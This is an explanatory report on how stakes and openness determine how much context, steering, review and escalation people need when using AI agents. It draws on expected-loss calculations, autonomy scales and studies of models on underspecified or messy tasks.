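# How much human context and oversight high-stakes, open-ended AI tasks require

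## What makes a task high-stakes or open-ended, and where do people come in?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots, for work that ranges from converting a recipe's measurements to advising a ministry. Many of these systems also run as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as web search, code or files. A system that is reliable on a well-defined task whose answer anyone can check in seconds can be unreliable on a consequential task with no single right answer. How much people need to tell the system and how closely they need to watch its work depend largely on how high-stakes and open-ended the task is.

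### Stakes and openness

A task's stakes depend on how much harm a wrong answer or action would do and how hard that harm would be to undo. They rise with how badly any one person could be hurt and how many people could be affected. Reversibility is a separate factor from the amount of harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, classifies an email to a customer as irreversible, although most such emails could do little damage.

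The stakes of a task depend more on how the answer is used than on how the request is worded. For example, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that the same agent can reach different data, and so do different damage, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

A task is open-ended to the extent that its goal, method and standard of success are unsettled, so that reasonable people could defend several answers. Difficult tasks are not always open-ended. Proving a theorem may be very hard, but the statement is fixed and a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

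*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a mathematical model of human effort in AI-assisted work, splits something close to open-endedness into two quantities. Novelty is the share of decisions in which the agent cannot predict what the person wants. Verifiability is the extent to which a machine can check the result. A new algorithm that comes with automated tests is novel but easy to verify. A standard report is less novel, since the agent knows roughly what to write, but harder to verify because a person still has to read it. The split is useful because people need to supply information when a task is novel and judge the result when a machine can't check it well.

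Four tasks show that stakes and openness vary independently.

- **Converting units.** Five miles is about eight kilometres. The answer is fixed, and for a weekend walk an error costs almost nothing.
- **Drafting a toast.** A speech for a colleague's retirement could be funny, grave or short, and no test will pick the best version. A poor draft goes in the bin.
- **Calculating a drug dose from given data.** A doctor has ordered 15 milligrams per kilogram for a child who weighs 18 kilograms. The dose is 270 milligrams, and no other answer is defensible. A misplaced decimal point makes it 2,700.
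- **Recommending whether to expand or close a public programme.** Suppose the programme trains unemployed people for new jobs. It might aim at higher wages, at quick placement, or at reaching people whom no one else helps. Analysts can disagree about whom to compare the trainees with. Thousands of people may lose a service if the advice is wrong, and a closed programme is hard to reopen once its staff have left.

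A task can easily move from one category to another. A unit conversion becomes high-stakes when it is part of the dose calculation. The dose calculation is closed-ended only because someone has already supplied the order and the child's weight. If the child has a kidney condition that nobody mentioned, the dose may be dangerous even if the arithmetic is correct, and the question becomes whether to give the drug at all.

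The kind of help a system needs therefore depends on more than the stakes. Simple software could repeat the dose calculation independently, which would be very useful for catching errors. Repeating the calculations would help very little with the programme recommendation, because the chosen goal may be wrong even if all the numbers are right.

### Context, steering and review

Before an AI system starts work, people supply context, which is the information it needs about the case, their aims and the setting but cannot work out for itself. While it works, they can steer it by correcting it or giving it new direction. They can also review its work, either by checking a finished answer or proposed action before it takes effect or by checking a sample afterwards.

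The definition of context covers only what an agent cannot work out for itself. Anthropic separates gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent filing travel receipts can look up the company's limit on hotel bills. An agent assessing the training programme can find past enrolment in the files, but not how the minister weighs higher wages against wider reach. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several agents at once. In that setting, research takes time and may turn up nothing, while a needless question may delay another agent that needs the person.

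In Liang's model, total human effort is the sum of specifying what is wanted, breaking the task into pieces, verifying the output and correcting errors. The first two happen mostly at the start, while verification and correction can happen at any point, and steering often means giving context late. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models this mathematically as a task with many stages, where the person can intervene at only some of them and each intervention takes effort, whether it clarifies intent, corrects content or gives feedback.

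Effort at one point can partly replace effort at another. A person who explains the aims of the training programme at the outset will find fewer wrong assumptions in the draft. With the toast, it makes sense to ask for a draft with almost no explanation, see what is wrong with it, and explain then, because people often discover what they want by reacting to something.

Steering can also replace part of a final review. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Confirming the work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The saving makes sense because an early mistake spoils whatever the agent builds on it. But saving time doesn't establish that people make better judgments on open questions this way.

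Approving a plan falls between giving the agent context and steering its work. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, the user can read, edit and approve the agent's whole plan before the agent acts, instead of approving dozens of separate actions. For the training programme, the user could spend ten minutes on the plan and settle which outcomes count and which comparison group to use. Finding those choices in a finished report would take much longer.

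The replacement is only partial, for two reasons. First, a check can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right answer is. Liang concludes that even perfect verification does not remove the work of specifying the task. A reviewer who rejects the programme report for measuring the wrong thing must still tell the agent what to measure.

The other reason is that work already done on a false assumption is hard to recover. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a quantity they call commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If C(t) is the commitment at time t, then

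value of the information at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

If half of the AI's actions so far depended on a goal it hadn't been given, supplying that goal now can help at most half as much as it would have at the start.

To test the idea, researchers removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks, barred the agents from asking for it, and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. The clearest results came from short tasks that required software tools. The score was the chance of at least one success in three tries.

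| When the agent received the missing information | Goal missing | Input data missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the expected actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so information given at the 10% mark arrived at the first or second action, which is nearly the same as giving it before the agent starts. Clarifying the goal had lost most of its value by the 30% mark. Gulati and colleagues describe information about input data as useful until roughly halfway, which seems generous, since at the 30% mark it added only three percentage points over no clarification. They also warn that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none, but in their coding tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit at the 90% mark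 still gave 68%, against 56% without it. The samples are small and the models date from late 2025, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the early drop for goals is large enough to take seriously.

Review is also limited by what the reviewer can see. In the experiment reported in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged whether an agent had completed its task. In the hardest case, the agent had left out a dependency between two steps, which was difficult to detect from the final output but visible in a display of the workflow.

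### In the loop, on the loop, oversight and control

A human is "in the loop" when a process waits for a person to act or approve, and "on the loop" when the process runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Both phrases are common in debates about autonomous weapons, where "in the loop" means a person must start the attack and "on the loop" means a person can abort it. In a hospital, a nurse who must confirm a dose before the pump starts is in the loop. Once the pump is running within preset limits, a nurse monitoring it is on the loop.

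Neither phrase guarantees that the person has any real influence. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that some systems include a human only as a formality, with no provision for that human to decide otherwise. A person on the loop also needs enough time to notice a fault, understand it and act before it causes harm. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise in this way, so engineers fix its limits in advance. In either position, oversight works only if the person can recognise a failure.

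Oversight, in the broad sense, covers all the arrangements by which people can understand, correct or stop an AI system, including steering and review. Manheim and Homewood use the word more narrowly. They distinguish it from control, which is operational, happens before or while the system runs, and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or happens afterwards, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them next time. For example, denying the agent that assesses the training programme permission to write to the trainees is control, while auditing its recommendations a year later is oversight.

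The distinction between human oversight and a human in the loop depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory with human inspectors at the end of an automated production line. A manager could describe it as a machine plus separate oversight, or as one system with humans in the loop. Under either description, an audit can find a wrongful closure of the programme, but preventing one requires something that acts earlier.

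### Levels of automation and of agent autonomy

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and computers, on which many later scales are based. It runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. On the middle levels, the computer chooses an action and either carries it out if the human approves, which is close to having a human in the loop, or tells the human in time to stop it, which is close to having a human on the loop.

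A single scale does not easily describe a system that automates some parts of a job and leaves others alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A ministry could let an agent collect nearly all the records on the training programme and run much of the analysis, but keep the recommendation and the closure in human hands. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work.

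*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper names five levels after the user's role in each, and illustrates them all with the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
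|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources and data, and stops only for passwords, obstacles or sign-off |
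| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

The model, tools and computer are the same in every row of the table, because autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An agent can be very capable and still have low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. A program that only does arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. A better model does not by itself require anyone to move down the table to greater autonomy.

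*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' internal agents by risk, adopts the scheme's five roles and requires stricter governance at the higher levels. In the five-role scheme, the "consultant" is the human and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scheme with an older scale on which the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a human calls on it.

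Anthropic's usage study found that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together. The model may pause to ask a question, and experienced users more often let it run without approving each step. Developers can therefore limit an agent's autonomy, but they don't fully determine how much it exercises within that limit. The study also scored risk and autonomy separately, each from 1 to 10. Automated checks of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

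*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends level 1 for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions. That advice matters more when a high-stakes task is also open-ended. At level 4 in the example, the agent picks the datasets by itself and then asks the user to confirm the report's format. That would be fine for a toast, but the choice of data is one of the things analysts disagree about for the training programme, so the agent would settle a substantive question by itself and leave the user to approve the layout.

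A level also leaves out what the person knows. Manheim and Homewood trace many failures of such scales to this gap, because the levels record who decides and who acts, while problems often start earlier, when the person loses track of the situation. Two officials might both be approvers of the programme report, even though one chose the comparison group before the agent began and the other has never heard of it.

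## How do stakes and openness determine how much checking is worth doing?

Making someone the approver doesn't settle how long they should spend on the work. Attention is limited, and checking everything closely would cancel much of the benefit of using AI. People usually decide by comparing the time and effort a check takes with the loss it would prevent on average.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose an AI system gives a wrong answer with probability p, and a wrong answer causes a loss L if people act on it. Without review, the expected loss is p × L, the average over many such tasks. The reviewer's catch rate, d, is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects, so review prevents an average loss of p × d × L. If a review costs c, it pays when

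p × d × L > c.

The standard version of this rule leaves out the catch rate, which is equivalent to setting d to 100%. This omission matters a great deal for open-ended tasks. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probability estimates, uses the standard version, a cost-loss model from the 1970s. An answer goes to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review as a share of the loss. At a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss but not if it costs 40%.

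In this illustration, an error in either the dose calculation or the recommendation on the training programme would cost $50,000.

| | Dose calculation | Programme recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Loss from an error (L) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Cost of review (c) | $100 | $1,500 |
| Expected loss without review | $1,000 | $5,000 |
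| Loss that review prevents | $600 | $1,000 |
| Does review pay? | Yes | No |

A pharmacist can redo the dose calculation in minutes. Someone reviewing the programme recommendation has to read a long report, examine the comparison group and consider whether the analysis pursued the right aim, and will still miss most of the serious faults. The review costs $1,500 but lowers the expected loss only from $5,000 to $4,000. This kind of review therefore isn't worth its price for the recommendation, even though the expected loss is five times that of the dose calculation. It would be well worth its price if the reviewer caught every error.

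Openness affects three of the four quantities. It raises p because the system may guess wrongly about aims, lowers d because the reviewer has no reference answer, and raises c because judging an argument takes longer than redoing a calculation. Stakes affect only L. Reviewing the dose pays off once an error would cost more than about $8,300, and reviewing the recommendation pays off once an error would cost more than $75,000.

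Closing a real programme that serves thousands of people could easily do more than $75,000 of harm. If the harm would be $5 million, the same weak review prevents $100,000 of expected loss and is obviously worth $1,500. But it leaves another $400,000 of expected loss. Passing the test only means that this review is better than none, which is a low standard for high-stakes, open-ended tasks.

The catch rate also combines two abilities, noticing an error and correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags likely mistakes in US food-assistance payments and people try to fix them. When reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. When reviewers corrected only 60% of those errors, 17 reached it. Failed corrections still took up review time, so the benefit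 of reviewing fell without any saving in time.

Reviewers can also make a correct answer worse. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes counting these cases separately from the errors that reviewers fix, the errors they accept and the ambiguities they pass on. Suppose the programme's reviewer turns one sound recommendation in fifty into an unsound one. That adds 90% × 2% × $50,000 = $900 of expected loss and leaves only $100 of the $1,000 benefit.

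### What to do when review fails the test

One option is to spend the money before the work starts. If a $300 briefing on the minister's aims and the right comparison group cut the chance of an error from 10% to 4%, the expected loss would fall from $5,000 to $2,000. The briefing would save three times as much as the review, for a fifth of the price. The review would then be even less worthwhile because there would be fewer errors to catch, unless the reviewer also attended the briefing and got better at spotting them.

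Another option is to improve the review. A $1,500 review saves money once it catches more than 30% of errors. A more expensive review can be better value. If having the agent list its assumptions and sources let a specialist catch half the errors for $2,000, the review would prevent $2,500 of loss.

The remaining option is not to delegate the task, which means comparing the total cost of using the agent with that of using people. Suppose the ministry's own analysts would cost $2,500 more than the agent and would err 4% of the time. Adding the $2,000 expected cost of their errors gives a total of $4,500, less than the unreviewed agent's $5,000. If the analysts cost $4,000 more, the agent would be cheaper despite its errors.

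*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, concludes that a tool is worth using when checking its output takes much less effort than doing the work by hand, as with extracting fields from documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as in work that depends on judgement. That seems right if someone has to check every output in full. It is less clear when a good briefing could prevent most of the errors.

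*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reduces the choice to a break-even time per defect. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. A team that can't estimate that time exactly may still know whether it is above or below ten hours.

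### How long to check

The basic rule treats review as something people either do or skip, but a reviewer can also spend two minutes or two hours. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed a defect falls exponentially with time. Checking is worth starting only if the system's error rate is above a threshold:

threshold = average time to find a defect ÷ (time lost if it escapes − time to repair it).

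If a defect takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but wastes 600 if missed, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. It is then worth spending about 12 minutes checking each task from a system that errs 10% of the time, and less than a minute if the system errs 1% of the time.

Openness mostly affects the time it takes to find a defect. If finding the flaw in a programme recommendation took an hour on average, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile would rise to about 10% at the same stakes. Higher stakes would lower it.

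The model also predicts that a better system won't always produce better finished work. A reviewer who knows the error rate checks only until the share of escaped defects falls to the threshold, so improving the system shortens the checking but doesn't change the quality. Quality improves only when the system's error rate drops below the threshold, checking gets easier, or the stakes rise.

That prediction depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. In the same example, a reviewer who believes the system is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of clock time but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra defects are counted. Lijo tested the direction of this effect with an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures. When the reviewer was told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a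 wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used one model and no people, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it measures human behaviour.

People may also check too little because the loss falls on someone else. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer who skims a code change is making a cost-benefit decision, and shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. An organisation can therefore base its review budget on the full $50,000 loss and still get a reviewer who checks as if much less were at stake.

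### When a question is worth asking

Supplying context also takes someone's time, because the agent has to interrupt them to get it. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) showed how to calculate the value of a piece of information before anyone has it. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that would go to the lowest bidder, and asked how much it would be worth to the company to learn the lowest rival bid. That knowledge is worth the company's expected profit with it minus its expected profit without it.

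*ECE 307*, a university course on engineering decisions, teaches that information has no value if it would not change the decision. It also teaches that a real expert's advice can never be worth more than perfect information.

The same reasoning tells an agent when to ask a clarifying question. Suppose the agent assessing the training programme thinks there is a 70% chance that the minister cares most about wages and a 30% chance that the priority is reach. Pursuing the wrong aim would waste $5,000 of work. Without asking, the best guess is wages, with an expected loss of 30% × $5,000 = $1,500. A clear answer would remove that loss, so the question is worth asking if it costs less than $1,500 of the minister's time. In general, an agent should ask when

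chance of a wrong guess × loss from a wrong guess > cost of asking.

The review rule applies to answers as well as reviewers. A vague answer that removed only half the expected loss would be worth $750. If the evidence supported closing the programme under either aim, the question would be worth nothing, however unsure the agent was about the minister's priorities.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied expected value to software that could act, ask or do nothing. The program, LookOut, read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and chose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that scheduling a wanted meeting, or leaving the user alone when no meeting is wanted, scores 1 and the wrong choice scores 0. Asking scores 0.8, because it leads to the right outcome but interrupts the user. The program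 should then do nothing when the probability is below 20%, schedule the meeting when it is above 80%, and ask in between. If scheduling an unwanted meeting were much worse, scoring −3, the program should schedule a meeting without asking only when the probability is above 95%.

An agent that stops asking questions at a fixed confidence level cannot adjust its checking to the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with calculating the value of each question, using a guessing game where a correct animal earned 1 point, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, and every question carried the same small penalty. In one pair of games, an agent that always stopped at 90% confidence gave the wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The agent that calculated each question's value asked thirteen and got the diagnosis right, and it stopped much earlier than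 the threshold agent in the animal game.

With GPT-4.1, the value-of-information agent asked more questions on average than the 90% agent in both games, about 11 against 8 for animals and 8 against 6 for diagnoses. It was also more accurate, at 74% against 59% for animals and 78% against 65% for diagnoses. So calculating the value of questions improved the results, but the pattern of asking less when little was at stake did not hold on average. Dong and colleagues also restricted the agents to closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, which suit a diagnosis from a list better than a discussion of what a programme is for.

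Reversibility matters because a later correction can replace a question asked in advance. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked fewer questions in advance and needed fewer clarifications overall when a simulated user could correct its answers afterwards. Relying on later corrections suits the retirement toast, but not the closure of the programme, which is hard to undo.

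### When to hand the case to a person

Escalation means the system passes a case to a person to decide. In the classic method, the system answers when its confidence meets a threshold and otherwise rejects the case. Chow derived the best possible threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on automatic pattern recognition.

The same calculation gives the confidence threshold. If handing over a case costs c and a wrong answer costs L, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c/L. If a handover costs $100, the threshold is 99.8% when a mistake costs $50,000 and 80% when it costs $500. A single threshold therefore can't suit every use of a system, and Lonkar argues that each organisation should set its own limits before it sees the test results.

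Chow's rule gives every handover the same cost, which ignores the possibility that the person will get the case wrong too. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced that assumption. In "learning to defer", a system learns from examples of an expert's decisions when that expert is likely to do better, and hands over only the cases where its own expected error is at least as high as the expert's. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed charge for consulting the expert. Escalation then pays when

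(system's error rate − person's error rate) × L > cost of consulting the person.

If a system is 90% sure of a diagnosis, a threshold of 95% would send the case to a doctor, but the handover makes the outcome worse if the doctor is right only 85% of the time on cases like this one. A system that is 97% sure would pass the threshold, but it should still hand over a $50,000 decision if a doctor who can examine the patient would be right 99.5% of the time. The 2.5-point difference in accuracy is worth $1,250, far more than most consultations cost. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information the system lacks, which is often the case when context is missing.

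They also show why building the system first and deciding on handovers later can be a mistake. In their example, an expert handles one large group of cases perfectly, and the system is too simple to learn both that group and a smaller one. A system trained alone does badly on both groups because it is fitted to both at once, while one trained together with the handover rule leaves the large group to the expert and learns the small one well.

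Learning to defer requires past cases with known correct answers, so that the system can learn where it or the expert went wrong. Open tasks provide fewer such cases. A ministry has none for programme closures, and if two experts disagree about a closure, it may be unclear which of them is wrong.

### Objections to the calculation

For rare and severe harms, nobody knows p, the probability of an error, with much precision. The economist Zeckhauser says that optimisation works well in investing when the probabilities are known, but that they often are not. A clean record helps less than people might expect, because it has to be very long to show that errors are rare. By Lijo's calculation, the number of clean audits needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level is about three divided by that level. Suppose an error would cost $10 million, and a $500 review would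 catch half of such errors. Review is then worth its cost if p is above one in 10,000, and showing that p is lower would take about 30,000 clean audits. AI systems' own estimates don't yet solve this problem. The models that Dong and colleagues tested estimated their chances of being right less accurately for diagnoses than for animals.

Instead of estimating p, the organisation can work out how low p would have to be for review to be a waste, and ask whether anyone can show that it is that low. For the $10 million harm, usually no one can, so the review should go ahead. Lijo's model supports erring towards review. In the example with 5 minutes to find a defect, trusting the system ten times too much loses 33.5 minutes per task, while trusting it ten times too little loses about 7. But reviewing one draft also delays everything else waiting for the same reviewer. When that delay is counted,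 as in *Queue & AI* (2026), a draft that looks safe enough should go through unread.

"Error" may also have no settled meaning on an open task. If two competent analysts can defend opposite recommendations, there may be no fact about whether the agent's version is one of the 10% that are wrong. Lijo's working definition of a defect is whatever the task's owner would send back. This is practical and works well enough for the retirement toast, but less well for the training programme, because the minister might happily accept a report that ignores the people who would lose the service.

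It also helps to score answers on a continuous scale, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do, rather than as right or wrong. The expected-loss rule can use such a scale too. If 60% of the agent's recommendations were as good as the best available, 30% were $5,000 worse and 10% were $35,000 worse, the expected shortfall would be $1,500 + $3,500 = $5,000, the same as before. Review would be worth the amount by which it reduced that shortfall. Someone still has to decide whose losses count and how much, because no formula can determine that. On the most open tasks, that decision probably matters more than refining the estimate of p.

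The calculation also treats each case as separate, but thousands of organisations may use the same model and receive the same mistake. Suppose a model mishandles doses for patients with kidney disease, and a check for that fault would cost $100 but prevent an average of only $40 in losses at one hospital. The hospital would sensibly skip it. If twenty hospitals used the model and one report led to a fix for all of them, the check would prevent an average of $800 in losses. Users acting alone will therefore check too little, so there is good reason for developers or regulators to pay for some of the checking and share the findings. Shared faults also weaken the evidence from audits. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations, and neither are 300 error-free doses from one ward.

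Some decisions may require a human even when review fails the test. A person who loses a place on the training programme may be owed a decision by someone who can explain it and answer for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* takes a similar view of software, where automated monitoring should direct people's attention but leave the verdict to a named person. It makes more sense to treat the human decision as a fixed requirement, and use the calculation for what remains open, than to count accountability as another benefit of review. Counting it that way would let a large enough saving elsewhere outweigh it, which people who regard it as a right reject. If the ministry must pay $1,500 for an official to sign off the recommendation anyway, a catch rate of 20% is a reason to give that official more time, better evidence and the power to refuse.

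## What happens to AI answers when a task is open or its context is missing?

The expected-loss calculation assumed that errors are more likely when a task is open. Researchers have tested a similar claim by giving models the same kind of task with more or less guidance. Other experiments test the effect of missing context by deleting information from a request and comparing the answers. A request is underspecified if it leaves out information needed to answer it well. A system can still respond to such a request with an answer that has no visible fault.

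### Tasks with less guidance

Saad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, asked five language models and seven software developers and researchers about the design of Java programs. One set of questions was about coupling, which is how much one component of a program, or "class", depends on another. The easiest version was to check whether a stated link between classes was real. The next was to find what was linked to a given starting point. The open-ended version was to find every linked pair from the code alone. The study also mixed in unrelated classes as noise. A score of 1 means finding every real link and reporting no false ones.

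| Task | Unrelated code | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a stated link | Much | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Find links from a starting point | Little | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Find links from a starting point | Much | 0.823 | 0.733 |
| Find every link | Little | 0.778 | 0.691 |
| Find every link | Much | 0.483 | 0.377 |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models widens as guidance falls and noise rises. The gap was clearly wider when the task was to find a link than when it was to confirm one. Removing the starting point as well widened it further only when there was a lot of unrelated code, and by then people's own scores had fallen by about half. Each figure is based on at most seven questions, and the models were small or inexpensive, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

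The failures occurred because the models skipped classes. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for 10 classes and 780 for 40. In the two guided versions, the written reasoning of the three DeepSeek models typically covered more than 90% of the classes. In the open-ended version with the most noise, the largest model's reasoning covered about 61%. The finished list of links doesn't show which classes the model skipped, so a reviewer would have to repeat much of the search to find out.

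Each of these tasks had a known correct answer, so only the method was open. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) studied work with less settled answers in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*. They tested models on five tasks involving software requirements, which describe what a program has to do. The models were good at sorting users' requests into categories but only moderately good at writing specifications. The researchers conclude that more complex tasks need more human supervision, but they inferred this from output quality and did not measure supervision. They also used small models for three of the tasks and much larger ones for the other two.

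One comparison within the study avoids that problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 searched the chat archive of the Rust programming language project for discussions relevant to either a broad project goal or a specific item on the project's issue list. The broad goals were usually harder. With a plain instruction, an average of 59% of the models' top five suggestions were relevant for goals and 73% for issues. With an instruction to reason step by step, the averages were 73% and 77%, though DeepSeek-R1 did better on goals than on issues.

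### Messier tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, scored software and research tasks for "messiness", with one point for each of 16 factors (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). For example, a task earned a point if its instructions left the scoring partly unexplained, or if an early mistake could permanently lower the result. Compared with what a task's length predicted, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each messiness point.

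The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Most high-stakes, open-ended work is probably outside the range they measured. They also chose the factors partly because they expected models to struggle with them, which may exaggerate the effect.

Models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but they improved just as much on them. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner group. Models have improved a great deal since. METR summarises a model's ability as its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 study. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by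 January 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the updated test added longer ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth on the updated test at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Longer tasks tend to be messier, but these figures don't separate length from messiness, so they can't show whether the 8-point penalty has shrunk.

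A task that is messier for people may not be harder for a model. In one METR task, people and models had to find a fact in a folder of research papers. When the researchers gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question, the time people took rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The slightly wrong name in the original question had hurt o1 more than having no name did. The question mentioned the "AR report", while the file used the name "ARA report", and o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed.

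### Research questions with something left out

Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Developers usually test them on carefully worded, complete questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the agents on less complete questions in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, using a method they named UNDERSPEC-DR.

Over two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science asked an agent, DR Tulu, questions from their own work. If one of its reports didn't meet their expectations, they rewrote the question and tried again until one did. In 176 of the 203 resulting pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information missing from the first.

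- **Scope** was missing from 45% of the 176 first questions. This includes the period, place, population or field that the researcher had in mind.
- **Terminology** was missing from 37%, where the researcher had used a general word instead of a precise technical one.
- **Preferences** were missing from 33%. These are the criteria, comparisons or format that the researcher wanted.

About a fifth of the first questions lacked more than one of these. Three people are too few to show how often researchers in general omit each kind, but real users did make these omissions.

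Wen and colleagues then took complete questions from three existing tests and had a language model remove one or all three kinds of information. Two of the researchers checked the results. As a further check, another model tried to tell the shortened questions from the junior researchers' real first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

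Three agents answered the complete and incomplete versions, and an AI judge scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. These are the average scores out of 100 on ResearchQA, a test built from scholarly questions.

| Version of the question | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79 | 61 | 84 |
| Without preferences | 69 | 50 | 76 |
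| Without scope | 62 | 47 | 68 |
| Without precise terms | 57 | 45 | 62 |
| Without all three | 29 | 22 | 33 |

Removing all the information cut scores on this test by 60% to 65%. The drops were smaller on the other two tests, at 26% to 53% on one and 40% to 45% on the other. Removing a single kind of information also lowered scores less on those two tests, and several of those differences could be due to chance.

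Some loss was inevitable, because a good answer to the shortened question could still miss what the original required. The same problem affects real users, who still need the same information when their question leaves something out. One complete question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. In another question, the score fell from 75 to 25 when "a fungus" replaced the name of the species.

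Other omissions were harmless. When a question asked how a drug treats moderate-to-severe eczema, the answer scored 100 with or without the words "moderate-to-severe", because the drug is usually used for eczema of that severity. The answer to a question about improving a mineral's capacity to absorb gases scored higher when the question used vaguer terms. A missing detail does harm when the system's most likely guess differs from what the user meant.

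The search records fit this explanation. When questions were incomplete, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the question. More came from neither the question nor anything the agents had read, which suggests they relied more on associations learned in training. The agents found more new documents but made no more use of what they had read when choosing the next search. They rarely stopped to ask for the missing detail.

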